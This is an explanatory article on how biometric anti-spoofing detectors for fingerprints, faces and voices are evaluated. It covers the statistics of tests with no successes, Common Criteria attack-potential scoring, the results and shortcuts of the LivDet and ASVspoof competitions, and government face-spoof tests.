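Fifteen subjects is a small number for a biometric test. The same document requires 245 subjects at its more demanding certification levels to measure how often the system confuses one person with another. The laboratory can store their samples and compare them by computer, which gives 29,890 pairs of people. Testers often cannot reuse data this way when they work with fakes, because many detectors rely on additional sensors. ISO/IEC warns that even slight changes in hardware or software could make earlier measurements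 useless, so testers may have to present the fakes again to every new product.

### The arithmetic of zero successes

Suppose the system rejects a species in all 150 transactions. The measured success rate is 0%, but a species that worked once in 1,000 tries would probably have given the same result. The textbook confidence interval doesn't help, because its margin of error is calculated from the measured rate, and a rate of zero gives a margin of zero. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) simulated tests of text classifiers and found this interval among the least accurate, sometimes containing the true value far less often than the stated 95%.

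A better method is to find the highest true rate at which a run of failures would still be plausible. If each trial succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent trials all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 150, the bound is 1.98%. If the true rate were any higher, fewer than one such test in 20 would end without a success. When n is large, the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and here it gives 2%. Medical researchers use the same reasoning when a small trial records no side effects. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* favours the full formula because it also works for confidence levels other than 95%.

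The calculation assumes 150 independent trials, but the transactions come from only 15 instruments. A cast that fails once because of a bubble in its ridges will probably fail again. The intraclass correlation ρ measures how alike the outcomes from one instrument are. At ρ = 0, knowing one outcome does not help to predict the next from the same instrument. At ρ = 1, all ten outcomes are identical. Each trial is correlated with the m − 1 others that use the same instrument, which multiplies the variance of the measured rate by a factor called the design effect:

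design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With ten trials per instrument and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The effective number of trials, which is how many independent trials would give the same precision, is 150/5.5, or about 27. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/27, or about 11%, and the full formula gives 10.4%.

| Correlation ρ | Design effect | Effective number of trials | 95% upper bound (rule of three) |
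|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 150 | 2.0% |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 54 | 5.6% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 27 | 11.0% |
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 20.0% |

The intraclass correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, and a test with no successes cannot provide a better estimate because all its outcomes are the same. According to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, most intraclass correlations in practice lie between 0 and 0.20. Ten trials with one cast probably have more in common than ten students in one seminar group, so a higher value seems reasonable.

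Putting the effective number into the formula is also an approximation. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (Noonan, 2026) uses the same correction for a related problem and cautions that it makes variances equal but does not exactly replace the sample size. The true bound depends on how success rates vary between instruments. If most instruments never work and the rest work slightly more than half the time, a direct calculation at ρ = 0.5 gives a bound of about 10%. The beta-binomial model instead lets success rates vary continuously. Schuckers's *Distribution-Free Statistical Methods for Biometric Performance Evaluation* lists this model for repeated trials by the same people. For the 15 instruments at the same correlation, the model gives a bound of about 7%.

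An evaluator can avoid choosing a correlation by counting instruments instead of transactions. None of the 15 instruments succeeded in any of its ten transactions. If the instruments are independent, the full formula with n = 15 gives a 95% upper bound of 18% on the share of such instruments that would succeed at least once in ten transactions. The success rate per transaction cannot be higher than that share, so 18% is also an upper bound on that rate.

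The FIDO Alliance is similarly cautious in its calculation for honest users. In the smaller version of its test, 25 subjects make ten transactions each. If the system rejects none of them, the Alliance counts 25 trials rather than 250. At its chosen confidence level of 80%, 1.61 replaces the 3, so the upper bound is 1.61/25, or 6.4%. For fakes, it calculates no bound and only compares the number of successes in 150 attempts with a pass mark. If it applied its method for honest users to 15 instruments with no successes, the bound would be about 11%, even at the lower confidence level.

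When a test records some errors, evaluators can estimate the uncertainty by bootstrapping. They repeatedly draw subjects at random from the test, together with all their trials, and record how much the error rate varies. Drawing whole subjects preserves the correlation between their trials. In an example from Schuckers, a system wrongly rejected 0.86% of attempts in one group and 2.14% in another, with 312 attempts by 26 people in each group. Although the second rate was two and a half times the first, the 95% interval for the difference ran from −3.84 to +1.71 percentage points, which includes zero, so evaluators could not conclude that the groups differed.

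Adding instruments usually improves a test more than running more trials with the same ones. At ρ = 0.5, each instrument can count for at most 1/ρ, or two, independent trials, so going from ten to 100 transactions per instrument raises the effective number only from 27 to 30. Doubling the number of instruments from 15 to 30, with ten transactions each, raises it from 27 to 55. Android requires at least ten people and ten attempts per person in its face tests, but recommends aiming for a margin of error of 5%. Its table gives 385 attempts per person for that margin, which takes ten people about 32 hours. If each person supplies one fake and the correlation is again 0.5, those 3,850 attempts count as about 20 independent ones, fewer than the 27 from the FIDO Alliance's 150.

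## How is an attacker's strength graded?

Suppose a fingerprint reader accepts two kinds of fake equally often. A beginner can make the first in a week, while the second takes an expert more than six months, so far more people could carry out the first attack. Evaluators therefore grade the effort an attack needs as well as measuring how often it succeeds. The effort grade is called the attack potential, and it determines which species of fake count towards a product's highest APCER.

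The idea of grading an attacker's strength comes from the Common Criteria, an international scheme under which independent laboratories evaluate the security of IT products. A protection profile sets out the security requirements for a class of products, and a security target describes how one product meets its requirements. The scheme has seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7. At higher levels, the evaluator examines the design more closely and tries attacks of higher potential.

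The ISO/IEC 19989 series adapts the scheme to biometrics. Its first part, *information security criteria and methodology for security evaluation of biometric systems framework*, provides the general method, the second covers recognition, and the third covers presentation attacks. The Common Criteria do not require every biometric product to detect fakes. For example, ISO/IEC says a border control system under an officer's constant watch may not need a detector, but a cash machine that relies on biometrics alone probably does. If a product has a detector, the evaluator must test it.

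### The factors

The general Common Criteria method scores an attack by the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access and equipment it needs. BEAT, a four-year European research project that began in 2012, adapted this list to biometrics. In ISO/IEC's summary, the BEAT scheme has six factors:

- Time is how long the attacker needs to develop and carry out the attack.
- Expertise ranges from that of a layman to that of several experts in different fields.
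- Knowledge of the product ranges from public information to secrets that only a few of the manufacturer's employees know.
- Access to the product covers how easily the attacker can obtain a copy to practise on and how freely they can use the real one.
- Access to the victim's trait depends on the kind of trait. A photograph of a face is often available online, but some traits require special equipment and the victim's cooperation.
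- Success rate is how reliably the attack works. An unreliable fake is less useful against a system that locks after a few failures.

Not all the documents divide the factors this way. The BEAT report *Description of metrics for the evaluation of vulnerabilities to direct attacks* (Tekampe, Merle and colleagues, 2014) keeps equipment as a separate factor and counts the effort of obtaining the victim's trait as time. It treats reliability as part of access. Access is easy if a fake works within about three tries, medium if it needs five to ten, and difficult if it needs more than 50. The scale has no rating for fakes that need between ten and 50 tries.

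BEAT also scores an attack in two phases, as smart card evaluators already did. The identification phase covers devising the attack and showing that it works. The exploitation phase covers repeating it against a real target, possibly by a different person who has the first attacker's instructions. The attack's total score is the sum of the scores for the two phases. The distinction matters because one person may spend months finding a suitable material, and someone else can then follow the instructions in an afternoon.

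An attacker can usually carry out the same attack in several ways. A layman might need weeks to produce a fake that a skilled person could make in a day, so the layman's version gets more points for time and the skilled person's gets more for expertise. Tekampe and colleagues tell evaluators to rate every useful combination and keep the lowest score, because an attacker will choose the easiest route.

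### Two attacks scored

The BEAT report leaves the point values to a later document, but Common Criteria's *Characterizing Attacks to Fingerprint Verification Mechanisms* (2011) provides a point table and worked examples. In the simpler example below, the attacker has a mould of the victim's finger and looks for a material that fools an optical sensor. In the harder one, the attacker has only the victim's stored template, a list of points where ridges end or split, and must write software that reconstructs a whole fingerprint from it. Neither fingerprint reader has a detector for fake fingers.

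| Factor | Mould: devising | Mould: carrying out | Template: devising | Template: carrying out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a week: 1 | Under three days: 0 | Over six months: 19 | Under a day: 0 |
| Expertise | Layman: 0 | Layman: 0 | Expert: 6 | Layman: 0 |
| Knowledge of product | Public: 0 | Public: 0 | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Access to product | Unlimited: 0 | Unlimited: 0 | Unlimited: 0 | Unlimited: 0 |
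| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 1 | 0 | 25 | 0 |

The mould attack scores 1 point and the template attack 25. The guidance then converts scores into bands.

| Attack's score | Attack potential needed | Product resists attackers with |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20 | Basic | No rating |
| 20–27 | Enhanced-basic | Basic potential |
| 28–34 | Moderate | Enhanced-basic potential |
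| 35–42 | High | Moderate potential |
| Above 42 | Beyond high | High potential |

The last column is one level below the middle one because a product resists only attackers weaker than those who can defeat it. If the easiest successful attack scores 25, an attacker with enhanced-basic potential can defeat the product, but one with basic potential cannot. The newer biometric scheme that ISO/IEC describes also has a "minimal" level below basic.

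Liveness detection raises an attack's score. The Common Criteria guidance gives the mould attack 10 points against a reader with efficient liveness detection, which still leaves the product without a rating. It gives the attack 22 points against highly efficient liveness detection, enough for the product to be rated as resisting basic attackers. However, 11 of those 22 points reflect how hard it is for the attacker to learn how the detector works and to obtain a reader to practise on. If the design leaked and the manufacturer began selling the reader to anyone, the attack on the same detector would score only 11 and the product would lose its rating.

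Limits on the number of tries can also raise a score. In another example, a digital injection attack, the attacker feeds real fingerprint images into the system behind the sensor until one matches by chance, which takes about 1,000 tries. Without a limit, those tries take about an hour. If the system locks for an hour after every three failures, they take more than 13 days, or 39 if the attacker can reach the device only a third of the time. The score rises from 24 to 31, which moves the attack from enhanced-basic to moderate.

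The 2011 guidance leaves out the effort of obtaining the mould or the template because that effort depends too much on circumstances. CEN's *European requirements for biometric products Part 1* (2024), a working draft from the European Committee for Standardization, gives 4 points for moderately difficult access to the victim's trait and 8 for difficult access. It also uses different bands, with scores below 10 labelled "no rating", 10 to 19 basic and 20 to 29 enhanced-basic. With the timings and skills from the 2011 examples, CEN's values give the mould attack 7 points and the template attack 18 before access is counted. Adding 4 or 8 points for access moves each attack up one band. The values may have changed since the draft. A vote on a later part of the series, CEN's *Requirements for biometric products* (2026), closed in March 2026.

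### The standard set and the golden fake

A Common Criteria evaluator tests a detector in two ways. In the functional test, the evaluator presents a standard set of fakes and checks whether the error rates are within the required limits. The evaluator stops testing a product that fails, since there is little point in looking for subtle weaknesses in a detector that misses ordinary fakes.

In the vulnerability assessment, the evaluator acts as an attacker and tries to build a fake that gets through repeatedly. They start with well-known attacks, devise others, and stay within the attack potential chosen for the evaluation. ISO/IEC's basic rule is that a product fails if even one attack is repeatably successful, however well the product did in the functional test.

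Evaluators use the term "golden fake", which Tekampe and colleagues define as a fake made of a specific material that, once found, defeats a given scanner within very few attempts in almost all cases. They point out that a system that recognises 99% of fakes may still fail to withstand an attack, because the golden fake may be in the remaining 1%. In an example from the Common Criteria guidance, a gelatine fake opens three to five accounts almost at the first attempt, so the product fails even if it resists silicone, plasticine and glue.

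Like the highest APCER, this verdict reflects what a well-informed attacker could do. The functional error rates are more useful for estimating everyday risk, if the tested fakes resemble the ones attackers actually use.

Much of this approach began at the German Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). In slides from a project on fake fingers, BSI (2010) lists 12 scanners with optical, capacitive, thermal, electric-field and ultrasonic sensors. The project tested only five basic types of fake, and one of them fooled every scanning technology 100% of the time. The project's goals included assembling a toolbox of fakes and developing a Common Criteria method for certifying spoof detection. One motive was self-service border control, which Munde (2012) linked to rising passenger numbers and airports' need to guarantee transfer times.

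BSI wrote two protection profiles for fingerprint spoof detection. Both require a product to detect fakes, record security-relevant events, protect leftover data and control who can change its security settings. BSI also wrote a guide for evaluators, which became the basis of the ISO/IEC 19989 series.

BIO-iTC's *Evaluation Activities for collaborative PP-Module for Biometric enrolment and verification* (2021) shows how the two tests work together. BIO-iTC is a group of companies, government agencies, laboratories and academics that writes Common Criteria rules for unlocking devices with biometrics. In the functional test, the evaluator must try every fake in the group's shared toolbox, following the recipes for making them without changes. The developer states a maximum IAPAR, and no fake may reliably exceed it.

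For the vulnerability assessment, the evaluator selects the fakes with the highest IAPARs and tries to improve them. With a printed copy of a finger's veins, for example, the evaluator can adjust the camera's lighting, choose a person with thicker blood vessels, or practise holding the print at different distances. The improved fake must take about as much time and money as the original, because otherwise it might need more than the basic attack potential that these rules cover.

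The documents differ on how often a fake must succeed before the product fails. BIO-iTC fails a product only if a fake exceeds the maximum IAPAR and the evaluator can reproduce this reliably. CEN's draft has two options, and each type of product has an application profile, a set of requirements that specifies which one the laboratory must apply. One option limits the error rate. The other is stricter and treats an attack as a vulnerability once it has got past the product twice. If a developer states a maximum of 10% and a fake succeeds in eight of 100 presentations, the product passes under BIO-iTC's rule, but under CEN's stricter option the fake counts as a vulnerability and the verdict depends on its score.

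Readers of test reports also need to check what the verdicts mean. In CEN's *European requirements for biometric products Part 3* (2024), a "pass" in the functional phases means that the product behaved correctly, but a "pass" in the attack phase means that the attack succeeded and the product is vulnerable.

### Disagreements over scores

Attack scores depend on judgement, even though they look precise. In its comments on CEN's draft, BSI asks what "affordable" equipment means, since an attacker can order a sophisticated mask from a public service without owning the machine that makes it. BSI also objects that the definition of an expert seems to include anyone who owns a specialised tool. The draft calls access to a product easy if its price is reasonable. BSI asks whether a headset costing about $3,500 would qualify, and argues that price hardly matters to a determined attacker.

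Such judgements can change a product's rating. The 22-point example in the Common Criteria guidance gives 5 points for knowledge rated "< Sensitive" and 6 for access rated "< Difficult". Both values fall between steps in the point table, which gives 7 for sensitive knowledge and 10 for difficult access. An evaluator who used the full values would get 28 points instead of 22. The attack would then need moderate potential, and the product would resist enhanced-basic attackers instead of only basic ones.

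The guidance includes worked examples partly because they can help evaluators give similar scores. BIO-iTC suggests a rating for each attack in its toolbox, and evaluators who change it must report and justify the change. The suggested ratings are also open to revision, and in October BIO-iTC (2023) published a technical decision on those for curved fingerprint attacks. These measures should make scores more consistent, but evaluators could still agree on a wrong score.

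Laboratories can also reach different verdicts because they build different fakes. BIO-iTC acknowledges this problem when evaluators don't know how a detector works, and it created the shared toolbox to solve it. Evaluators must search for species published since the toolbox's latest version, but they can use a new one only after BIO-iTC has approved it and added it to the toolbox. This makes results more comparable but delays the use of new attacks in tests.

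The toolbox cannot remove differences in skill during the vulnerability assessment. Time also limits what a laboratory can find, and BIO-iTC expects evaluators to finish both tests within a week. *Biometric data injection attack detection*, which uses a scoring scheme similar to CEN's, allows 25 person-days for its middle level and at least 30 for its highest. Even 30 days is much less than the six months in the template example. Laboratories can partly make up for the limited time by using design documents or a specially configured product, but the CEN draft requires them to account for these advantages when they score the attack.

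Scores also go out of date when attack methods are published. The Common Criteria guidance warns that its examples assume unpublished methods, because most of the points, and all 25 in the template example, come from devising the attack. If someone published the reconstruction software and the recipe for the fake, that score could fall to 0, and a product that had resisted basic attackers would have no rating. The 22-point attack could fall to 4, since carrying it out still takes some skill and several attempts.

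Generative AI could lower scores in a similar way by replacing the attacker's skill. Suppose an expert needs more than 25 working days to devise a convincing video of a victim. CEN's table gives that time and expertise 15 points. If a new program lets a layman do it in less than a day, the time and expertise get 1 point, and the drop of 14 points is more than the width of a band. Access to the victim's trait would add no points, because the draft already rates faces and voices as easy to obtain.

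*Biometric data injection attack detection* notes that an attack's level can vary over time, but its scoring tables do not predict by how much. The score for carrying out the attack gives a rough indication, because only that score still applies once the method is public. Even that score can fall if the remaining work becomes easier. Evaluators should therefore date each rating and recalculate it when a new method or tool appears.

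## How do spoofing competitions test against attacks the entrants have not seen?

A laboratory that certifies a product works largely from published recipes for fakes, which the vendor may have prepared for. Competitions can measure how well detectors work on fakes their designers have never seen. The organisers typically give entrants some fakes to train on, then test the finished detectors on others. An attack is called known or unknown depending on whether the entrants had examples of its species.

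The two longest-running competition series are LivDet (the Liveness Detection Competition) and ASVspoof. LivDet has tested detectors of fake fingerprints since 2009 and later added separate contests for irises and faces. ASVspoof has tested detectors of fake speech since 2015.

### LivDet and its fake fingers

The University of Cagliari and Clarkson University founded LivDet, and neither has competed because that would be a conflict of interest. In the main contest, entrants have usually received a training set of real and fake fingerprint images and submitted software, which the organisers run on new images. In a parallel contest, entrants submit a complete device. The organisers tell them only some of the recipes for the fakes, then recruit volunteers, make the fakes and present them to the device. This contest drew one or two entrants each time until 2017, when it received nine official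 entries for detection alone and five that included matching.

In the first three editions of the main contest, the organisers used essentially the same materials throughout. Micheletto, Orrù and colleagues (2022) suspect in *Review of the Fingerprint Liveness Detection (LivDet) competition series* that this let entrants tune their detectors to particular materials. The organisers therefore added unknown materials to the test in 2015, and from 2017 they used completely different materials for training and testing. The table gives the average results of each edition's three best algorithms.

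| Edition | Algorithms entered | Test materials | Fakes missed (APCER) | Real fingers flagged (BPCER) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 4 | Known | 12.5% | 22.0% |
| 2011 | 3 | Known | 27.0% | 23.5% |
| 2013 | 11 | Known | 21.6% | 6.3% |
| 2015 | 12 | Known and unknown | 6.9% | 5.9% |
| 2017 | 17 | Unknown | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 2019 | 12 | Unknown | 4.8% | 4.2% |
| 2021 | 23 | Unknown | 27.0% | 1.1% |

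Comparisons between editions are rough because the scanners, fakes and entrants all changed. But both error rates fell between 2013 and 2019 while the test became harder, which suggests real progress. Deep learning probably contributed, since the winning entry in 2015 used it, as did the largest group of entries from 2019.

The results for 2021 have two likely explanations. One is ScreenSpoof, a new method that makes fakes from photographs of the fingerprints people leave on their phone screens, so the victim does not have to press a finger into a mould. LivDet had tried fakes made from lifted prints in 2013, but they were much less of a threat than moulded ones. ScreenSpoof fakes were at least as effective as moulded ones. *LivDet 2021 Fingerprint Liveness Detection Competition* (Casula, Micheletto and colleagues, 2021) reports that the method particularly affected the results.

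ScreenSpoof cannot be the whole explanation, because the three best algorithms also missed 17% of the moulded fakes. Micheletto and colleagues point to the training set, which, unusually, contained no glue-like material. A mixture called Mix 1 was unknown to entrants in both 2019 and 2021, but it was much harder to detect in 2021, when the training set contained only silicones and rubbers. The algorithms also differed between the two years, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that an unknown material is easier to detect if the training set contains something similar.

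Since 2019, entrants have also had to combine detection with matching, a change described in *LivDet in Action* (2019). Each algorithm returns a liveness score and an integrated score. The integrated score combines liveness with how well the finger matches the stored reference, and it determines whether the system accepts the user. The organisers can then measure how many fakes get through the whole system.

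The ninth edition, LivDet 2025, had only three participants. For the first time, the organisers supplied no training data, so the participants chose their own and declared it. *LivDet2025* (Orrù, Micheletto and colleagues, 2026) reports the following results from a challenge that scored detection without matching. Each cell gives the rates for two scanners, a Dermalog and a GreenBit.

| Algorithm | Real fingers flagged | Moulded fakes missed | ScreenSpoof fakes missed |
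|---|---|---|---|
| jiiov | 0.9% / 1.8% | 7.1% / 6.6% | 46.2% / 48.8% |
| Derm_C | 1.8% / 0.9% | 1.2% / 3.3% | 40.3% / 57.5% |
| UNIFESP | 13.3% / 2.2% | 8.2% / 15.4% | 13.2% / 28.1% |

All three algorithms missed more ScreenSpoof fakes than moulded ones, and two of them missed about half. Novelty may not explain all of this, because LivDet had used ScreenSpoof four years earlier and two participants trained on data from that edition. Letting participants choose their own data is realistic, but it makes it harder to separate known attacks from unknown ones. Dermalog, for example, trained its algorithm partly on internal data from the same model of scanner the organisers used in the test.

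Iris contests have also moved towards testing against unseen attacks. One part of the 2017 data has 1,200 training images and two test sets of 1,800 images each, one for known attacks and one for unknown attacks. *Compact Vision Models for Iris Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) still uses it as a benchmark. Sharma and colleagues note that the organisers added computer-generated irises in 2023, and unknown attacks and morphed images in 2025.

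*Cross-ethnicity Face Anti-spoofing Recognition Challenge* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes a contest outside the LivDet series that changed both the attack and the people between training and testing. Entrants trained their detectors on replayed videos of people from one ethnic group and were tested on printed photographs of people from two others. Of the 340 teams in the development stage, 11 reached the final of the track for ordinary colour video, and eight reached the final of a track that added depth and infrared images. The test is demanding, but a poor score could be due to the new attack, the new faces or both.

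### ASVspoof and its fake voices

The first ASVspoof competition, in 2015, covered synthetic speech and converted speech, in which software makes one person's voice sound like another's. The 2017 edition covered only replay attacks, in which an attacker plays a recording of the victim to the system's microphone. The 2019 and 2021 editions had separate tracks for the two kinds of attack, called logical access and physical access. The 2021 edition also had a track for deepfakes, fake recordings meant for places such as social media.

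*Anti-spoofing Methods for Automatic SpeakerVerification System* (2017) describes how the first edition separated known from unknown attacks. The organisers used ten programs to make fake speech. Entrants trained on the output of five, and the test included all ten. Sixteen teams took part, and the winner had an equal error rate (EER) of about 0.4% on the known programs and 2.0% on the unknown ones. Most of the error on the unknown programs came from one, the open-source speech synthesiser MaryTTS.

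The fifth edition, ASVspoof 5, ran in 2024 with 53 teams and had no replay track. In its telephone scenario, fake speech enters the line without passing through the air, which in the biometric standard's terms is closer to digital injection than to a presentation attack. These newest results are therefore less relevant than those from the older replay tracks for judging what a loudspeaker can do to a device's microphone.

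In other ways ASVspoof 5 is much harder than earlier editions. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026) report in *ASVspoof 5* that the genuine speech came from almost 2,000 people who recorded themselves on their own equipment. Earlier editions used about 100 people in studio conditions. Outside contributors made the fakes with 32 attack methods. Entrants received fakes from eight of these methods for training and another eight for development, and the test used the other 16. Seven of those 16 were adversarial, meaning the attackers passed the fake speech through a filter designed to mislead the detector, the speaker matcher or both.

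Entrants could compete under two conditions. In the closed condition, they could train a detector only on the competition's data. In the open condition, they could also use large speech models that others had trained on outside recordings. The better of the organisers' two baseline detectors had an equal error rate (EER) of 29.1%. The best entry reached 8.6% in the closed condition and 2.6% in the open one.

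All the test attacks were unknown, so there is no rate for known attacks to compare with these figures. But according to the attack list in *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024), seven of the 16 test attacks build on methods from the development set, for example by adding an adversarial filter. Entrants had therefore already seen attacks closely related to those seven.

MaryTTS, again among the attacks, was the hardest to detect in the closed condition but one of the easiest in the open condition. Two of the most modern voice-cloning systems were the easiest to detect in the closed condition. An old attack can therefore defeat a detector that handles newer ones well, and how hard it is to detect depends heavily on what the detector was trained on. Rankings also varied by attack, and the three best entries in the closed condition sometimes finished in reverse order from one attack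 to another.

### Unfamiliar sensors and recordings

A detector can also fail because the sensor or the recording conditions are new. LivDet tested this in 2023 with two scanners that entrants knew and two that they did not, according to *Deep Learning based Fingerprint Presentation Attack Detection* (Li and Ramachandra, 2023).

LivDet 2025 included a track for fingers photographed with a phone. Its only entry, from Dermalog, classified at least 95% of images correctly on two iPhones and a Samsung Galaxy. Orrù and colleagues note that its training data included images from sensors used in the test. On a Huawei phone that was new to it, accuracy fell to 56% because it rejected 93% of real fingers, though it missed only 0.1% of fakes. A tester who looked only at the share of fakes missed (the APCER) would have concluded that the detector worked better on the Huawei than on any other phone.

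Wang and colleagues ran a similar check on speech detectors after the competition. Four of the five best teams from the open condition agreed to run their unchanged systems on samples from older ASVspoof editions and from In-the-Wild, a collection of real and fake internet recordings of celebrities and politicians. Each sample had 3,000 real and 3,000 fake recordings.

| Test data | EER of the four systems |
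|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 3.3–4.3% |
| ASVspoof 2015 | 10.4–12.3% |
| ASVspoof 2019, logical access | 16.3–26.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, logical access | 13.1–25.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, deepfakes | 10.6–14.9% |
| In-the-Wild | 6.9–14.7% |

These systems were among the best in the world at detecting new attacks, but on synthetic speech from 2015 they made several times as many errors as that year's winner had. That speech was nine years old, so novelty can't be the only difficulty. Wang and colleagues conclude that current detectors overfit to the traits of particular datasets. Training on several datasets at once helped somewhat, but no combination they tried gave acceptable error rates everywhere.

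### What a single score rewards

Competitions usually rank entrants by a single number. In LivDet's matching challenge, that number is the percentage of all comparisons that a system gets right. In 2025, there were two comparisons with an ordinary impostor and two with a fake for every one with the genuine user, so a system that rejected everyone would score 80%.

One entry nearly did that. The last column below gives the RIAPAR, the sum of the two error rates, calculated from the published results.

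| Algorithm | Genuine users rejected | Fakes accepted | Accuracy | RIAPAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jiiov | 19.2% | 16.5% | 89.5% | 35.6% |
| UNIFESP | 99.7% | 0.2% | 79.9% | 99.9% |
| Derm_C | 18.8% | 50.7% | 75.8% | 69.5% |

UNIFESP ranks second by accuracy, although it rejected nearly every genuine user, and last by RIAPAR. Derm_C also did poorly, accepting half the fakes, but genuine users could log in. Its detector missed 96% of fakes in this challenge, far more than in the detection-only challenge, and Orrù and colleagues do not explain the difference.

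The detection-only challenge also had a composite score, the average of separate scores for speed, compactness and accuracy. On this score, jiiov beat UNIFESP by 0.85 to 0.82 because it was more than five times as fast, even though it was less accurate (83.3% compared with 87.3%). This trade-off may suit a phone maker, but the composite score does not measure security.

ASVspoof 5 ranked detectors by their minimum detection cost, not by their actual cost at a threshold fixed in advance. The winner of the open condition had a minimum cost of 0.075 but an actual cost of 1.0, the same as a detector that accepts every recording. Three of the top five systems had this problem. Their scores ran from 0 to 1, while the fixed threshold assumed a different scale. Wang and colleagues showed that a simple conversion greatly improved the winner's result, but without it, the winning system would have provided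 no protection at that threshold.

### The silence shortcut

Detectors learn whatever separates genuine from fake examples in their training data, which may have nothing to do with forgery. Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021), in *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, found such a shortcut in the 2019 ASVspoof data for synthetic speech. Genuine recordings tended to have much longer silences at the start and end than fake ones, probably because speech synthesisers usually produce no silence there.

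The team trained a small neural network on only the length of each recording's opening silence. It had an equal error rate (EER) of 15.1% on the test set, compared with 50% for guessing. The team then trained RawNet2, an established detector that ASVspoof used as a baseline, on recordings with and without the silences. Its EER was 3.6% with them and 15.5% without them. When the team trained a different detector on complete recordings and trimmed the silences only from the test set, its EER rose from about 7% to 35%.

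The trimming experiments make the problem look somewhat worse than it is. Silence also contains faint background noise, which a synthesiser may fail to imitate, so trimming removes a legitimate clue along with the shortcut. Trimming only the test recordings also makes them unlike the training recordings, which could itself cause errors. The single-number experiment avoids both weaknesses because it used only duration.

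A recent paper, *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, confirms the pattern. In the 2019 test set, the median opening silence was 0.77 seconds for genuine recordings and 0.05 seconds for fakes. A simple classifier that used only the silences at both ends had an EER of 18.8% or 23.4%, depending on the volume threshold for silence. On the In-the-Wild dataset, the same approach did no better than guessing. The fakes there had the longer opening silences, so a detector that had learned to treat a short opening silence as a sign of a fake could do worse than guessing.

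Entrants could benefit from the silences without knowing about them, since a neural network can find such a pattern by itself. Published scores from the 2019 edition may therefore exaggerate how well detectors recognise synthetic speech. The 2021 data had the same flaw, and the network that used one number had EERs of 17% and 20% on two of that edition's tracks.

For ASVspoof 5, the organisers removed the silences from the test recordings, but not all of them from the training set. *ASASVIcomtech* (2024), a paper by one of the entrants, found that speech begins immediately in most training recordings, and that those with a delay are either genuine or come from just two of the eight attacks. A detector can still learn to use the delay to tell genuine speech from spoofed speech, but this doesn't help it in the test.

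A test on unknown materials can also be too easy if the training data include the same people or the fakes are badly made. In LivDet's 2017 competition, some people's fingers appeared in both the training and test sets, and a novice made some of the fakes. Detectors recognised the material liquid Ecoflex very easily that year, but it was only about average in difficulty in 2019, although the training data were the same. Micheletto and colleagues attribute the difference to the shared people, the novice's fakes and the change of entrants.

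### Attackers who do not react

The main criticism of these competitions is that their attackers do not react. A real attacker can try a fake, see it fail and change it, but a recording in a fixed test set stays the same whatever the detector does. *LivDet 2017 Fingerprint Liveness Detection Competition 2017* (2018), the organisers' own report on that edition, calls spoofing an "arms-race problem", yet each edition covers only one round of attack and defence.

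The organisers of ASVspoof 5 let the attackers practise on surrogates, which are stand-in detectors and matchers. They first trained the surrogates on fake speech from one group of contributors. A second group cloned voices, tested the clones on the surrogates, and tuned its software based on the results. This group then used the tuned software to make the fakes for the development and test sets. In earlier editions, the organisers had checked only that the fakes could fool a matcher.

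This made the attacks stronger, but the attackers never saw the entrants' detectors. The surrogates included RawNet2 and AASIST, which the organisers also used as baselines, and this may partly explain why the baselines did so badly. Most of the best entries in the open condition used large pretrained speech models, which the attackers had not practised against. During the first phase, entrants could submit up to four times a day and see their results on part of the test set. They could therefore adapt to the attacks, which stayed fixed, whereas in real use the attacker can study a product that is already on sale.

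In 2025, LivDet included a challenge on adversarial robustness. The organisers trained a surrogate detector on fingerprints from the 2015 edition, altered images of fakes until the surrogate classified them as real, and tested the entries on the altered images. On one ScreenSpoof material, the share of fakes that jiiov missed rose from 31% to 78%. For UNIFESP it fell from 27% to 1%, so the alterations made those fakes easier to detect. Orrù and colleagues suggest that UNIFESP's design had too little in common with the surrogate for the attack to transfer. They call their attacks "relatively naive" and expect that better ones could do considerably more damage. The organisers altered image files, not fake fingers, so the results do not show whether the alterations would still work on a physical fake read by a scanner.

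With a fixed test set, every entrant faces the same fakes, and researchers can repeat the test years later. A human attacker who adapts to each product might work harder on one than another, which would make a ranking unfair. However, the attacks in a reused test may no longer be unfamiliar. ASVspoof released the answers after its early competitions, as *Introduction to Voice Presentation Attack Detection and Recent Advances* (2019) describes, and from then on anyone could tune a detector to those attacks. The University of Cagliari has decided not to share the LivDet 2025 test data, citing privacy law and the consent of the volunteers. This also keeps the fakes unfamiliar to future entrants, but outsiders cannot check the data for shortcuts like the one Müller and colleagues found.

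An error rate measured on a fixed set of fakes is best read as the minimum to expect against a capable attacker, who can see which fakes work and improve on them.

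## What did government tests of commercial products find?

Two US government agencies have tested commercial software for detecting face spoofs. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran such software on a private collection of stored images in 2023. The Department of Homeland Security added trials with volunteers using phones, in a 2024 demonstration and a 2025 "rally". Both agencies were interested in remote identity checks, where someone photographs their own face to open a bank account or apply for a government service and no guard is present to notice a mask.

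### Stored images at NIST

*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) reports results for 82 prototype algorithms from 45 developers, nearly all of them companies. NIST ran the algorithms on its own computers and kept the test images private. The images showed about 20,000 attacks of nine types and about 21,000 honest presentations. The algorithms worked only from ordinary colour photographs and videos, so the test left out detectors that use special hardware, such as infrared light, and detectors that ask the user to blink or turn their head. It also left out digital injection attacks.

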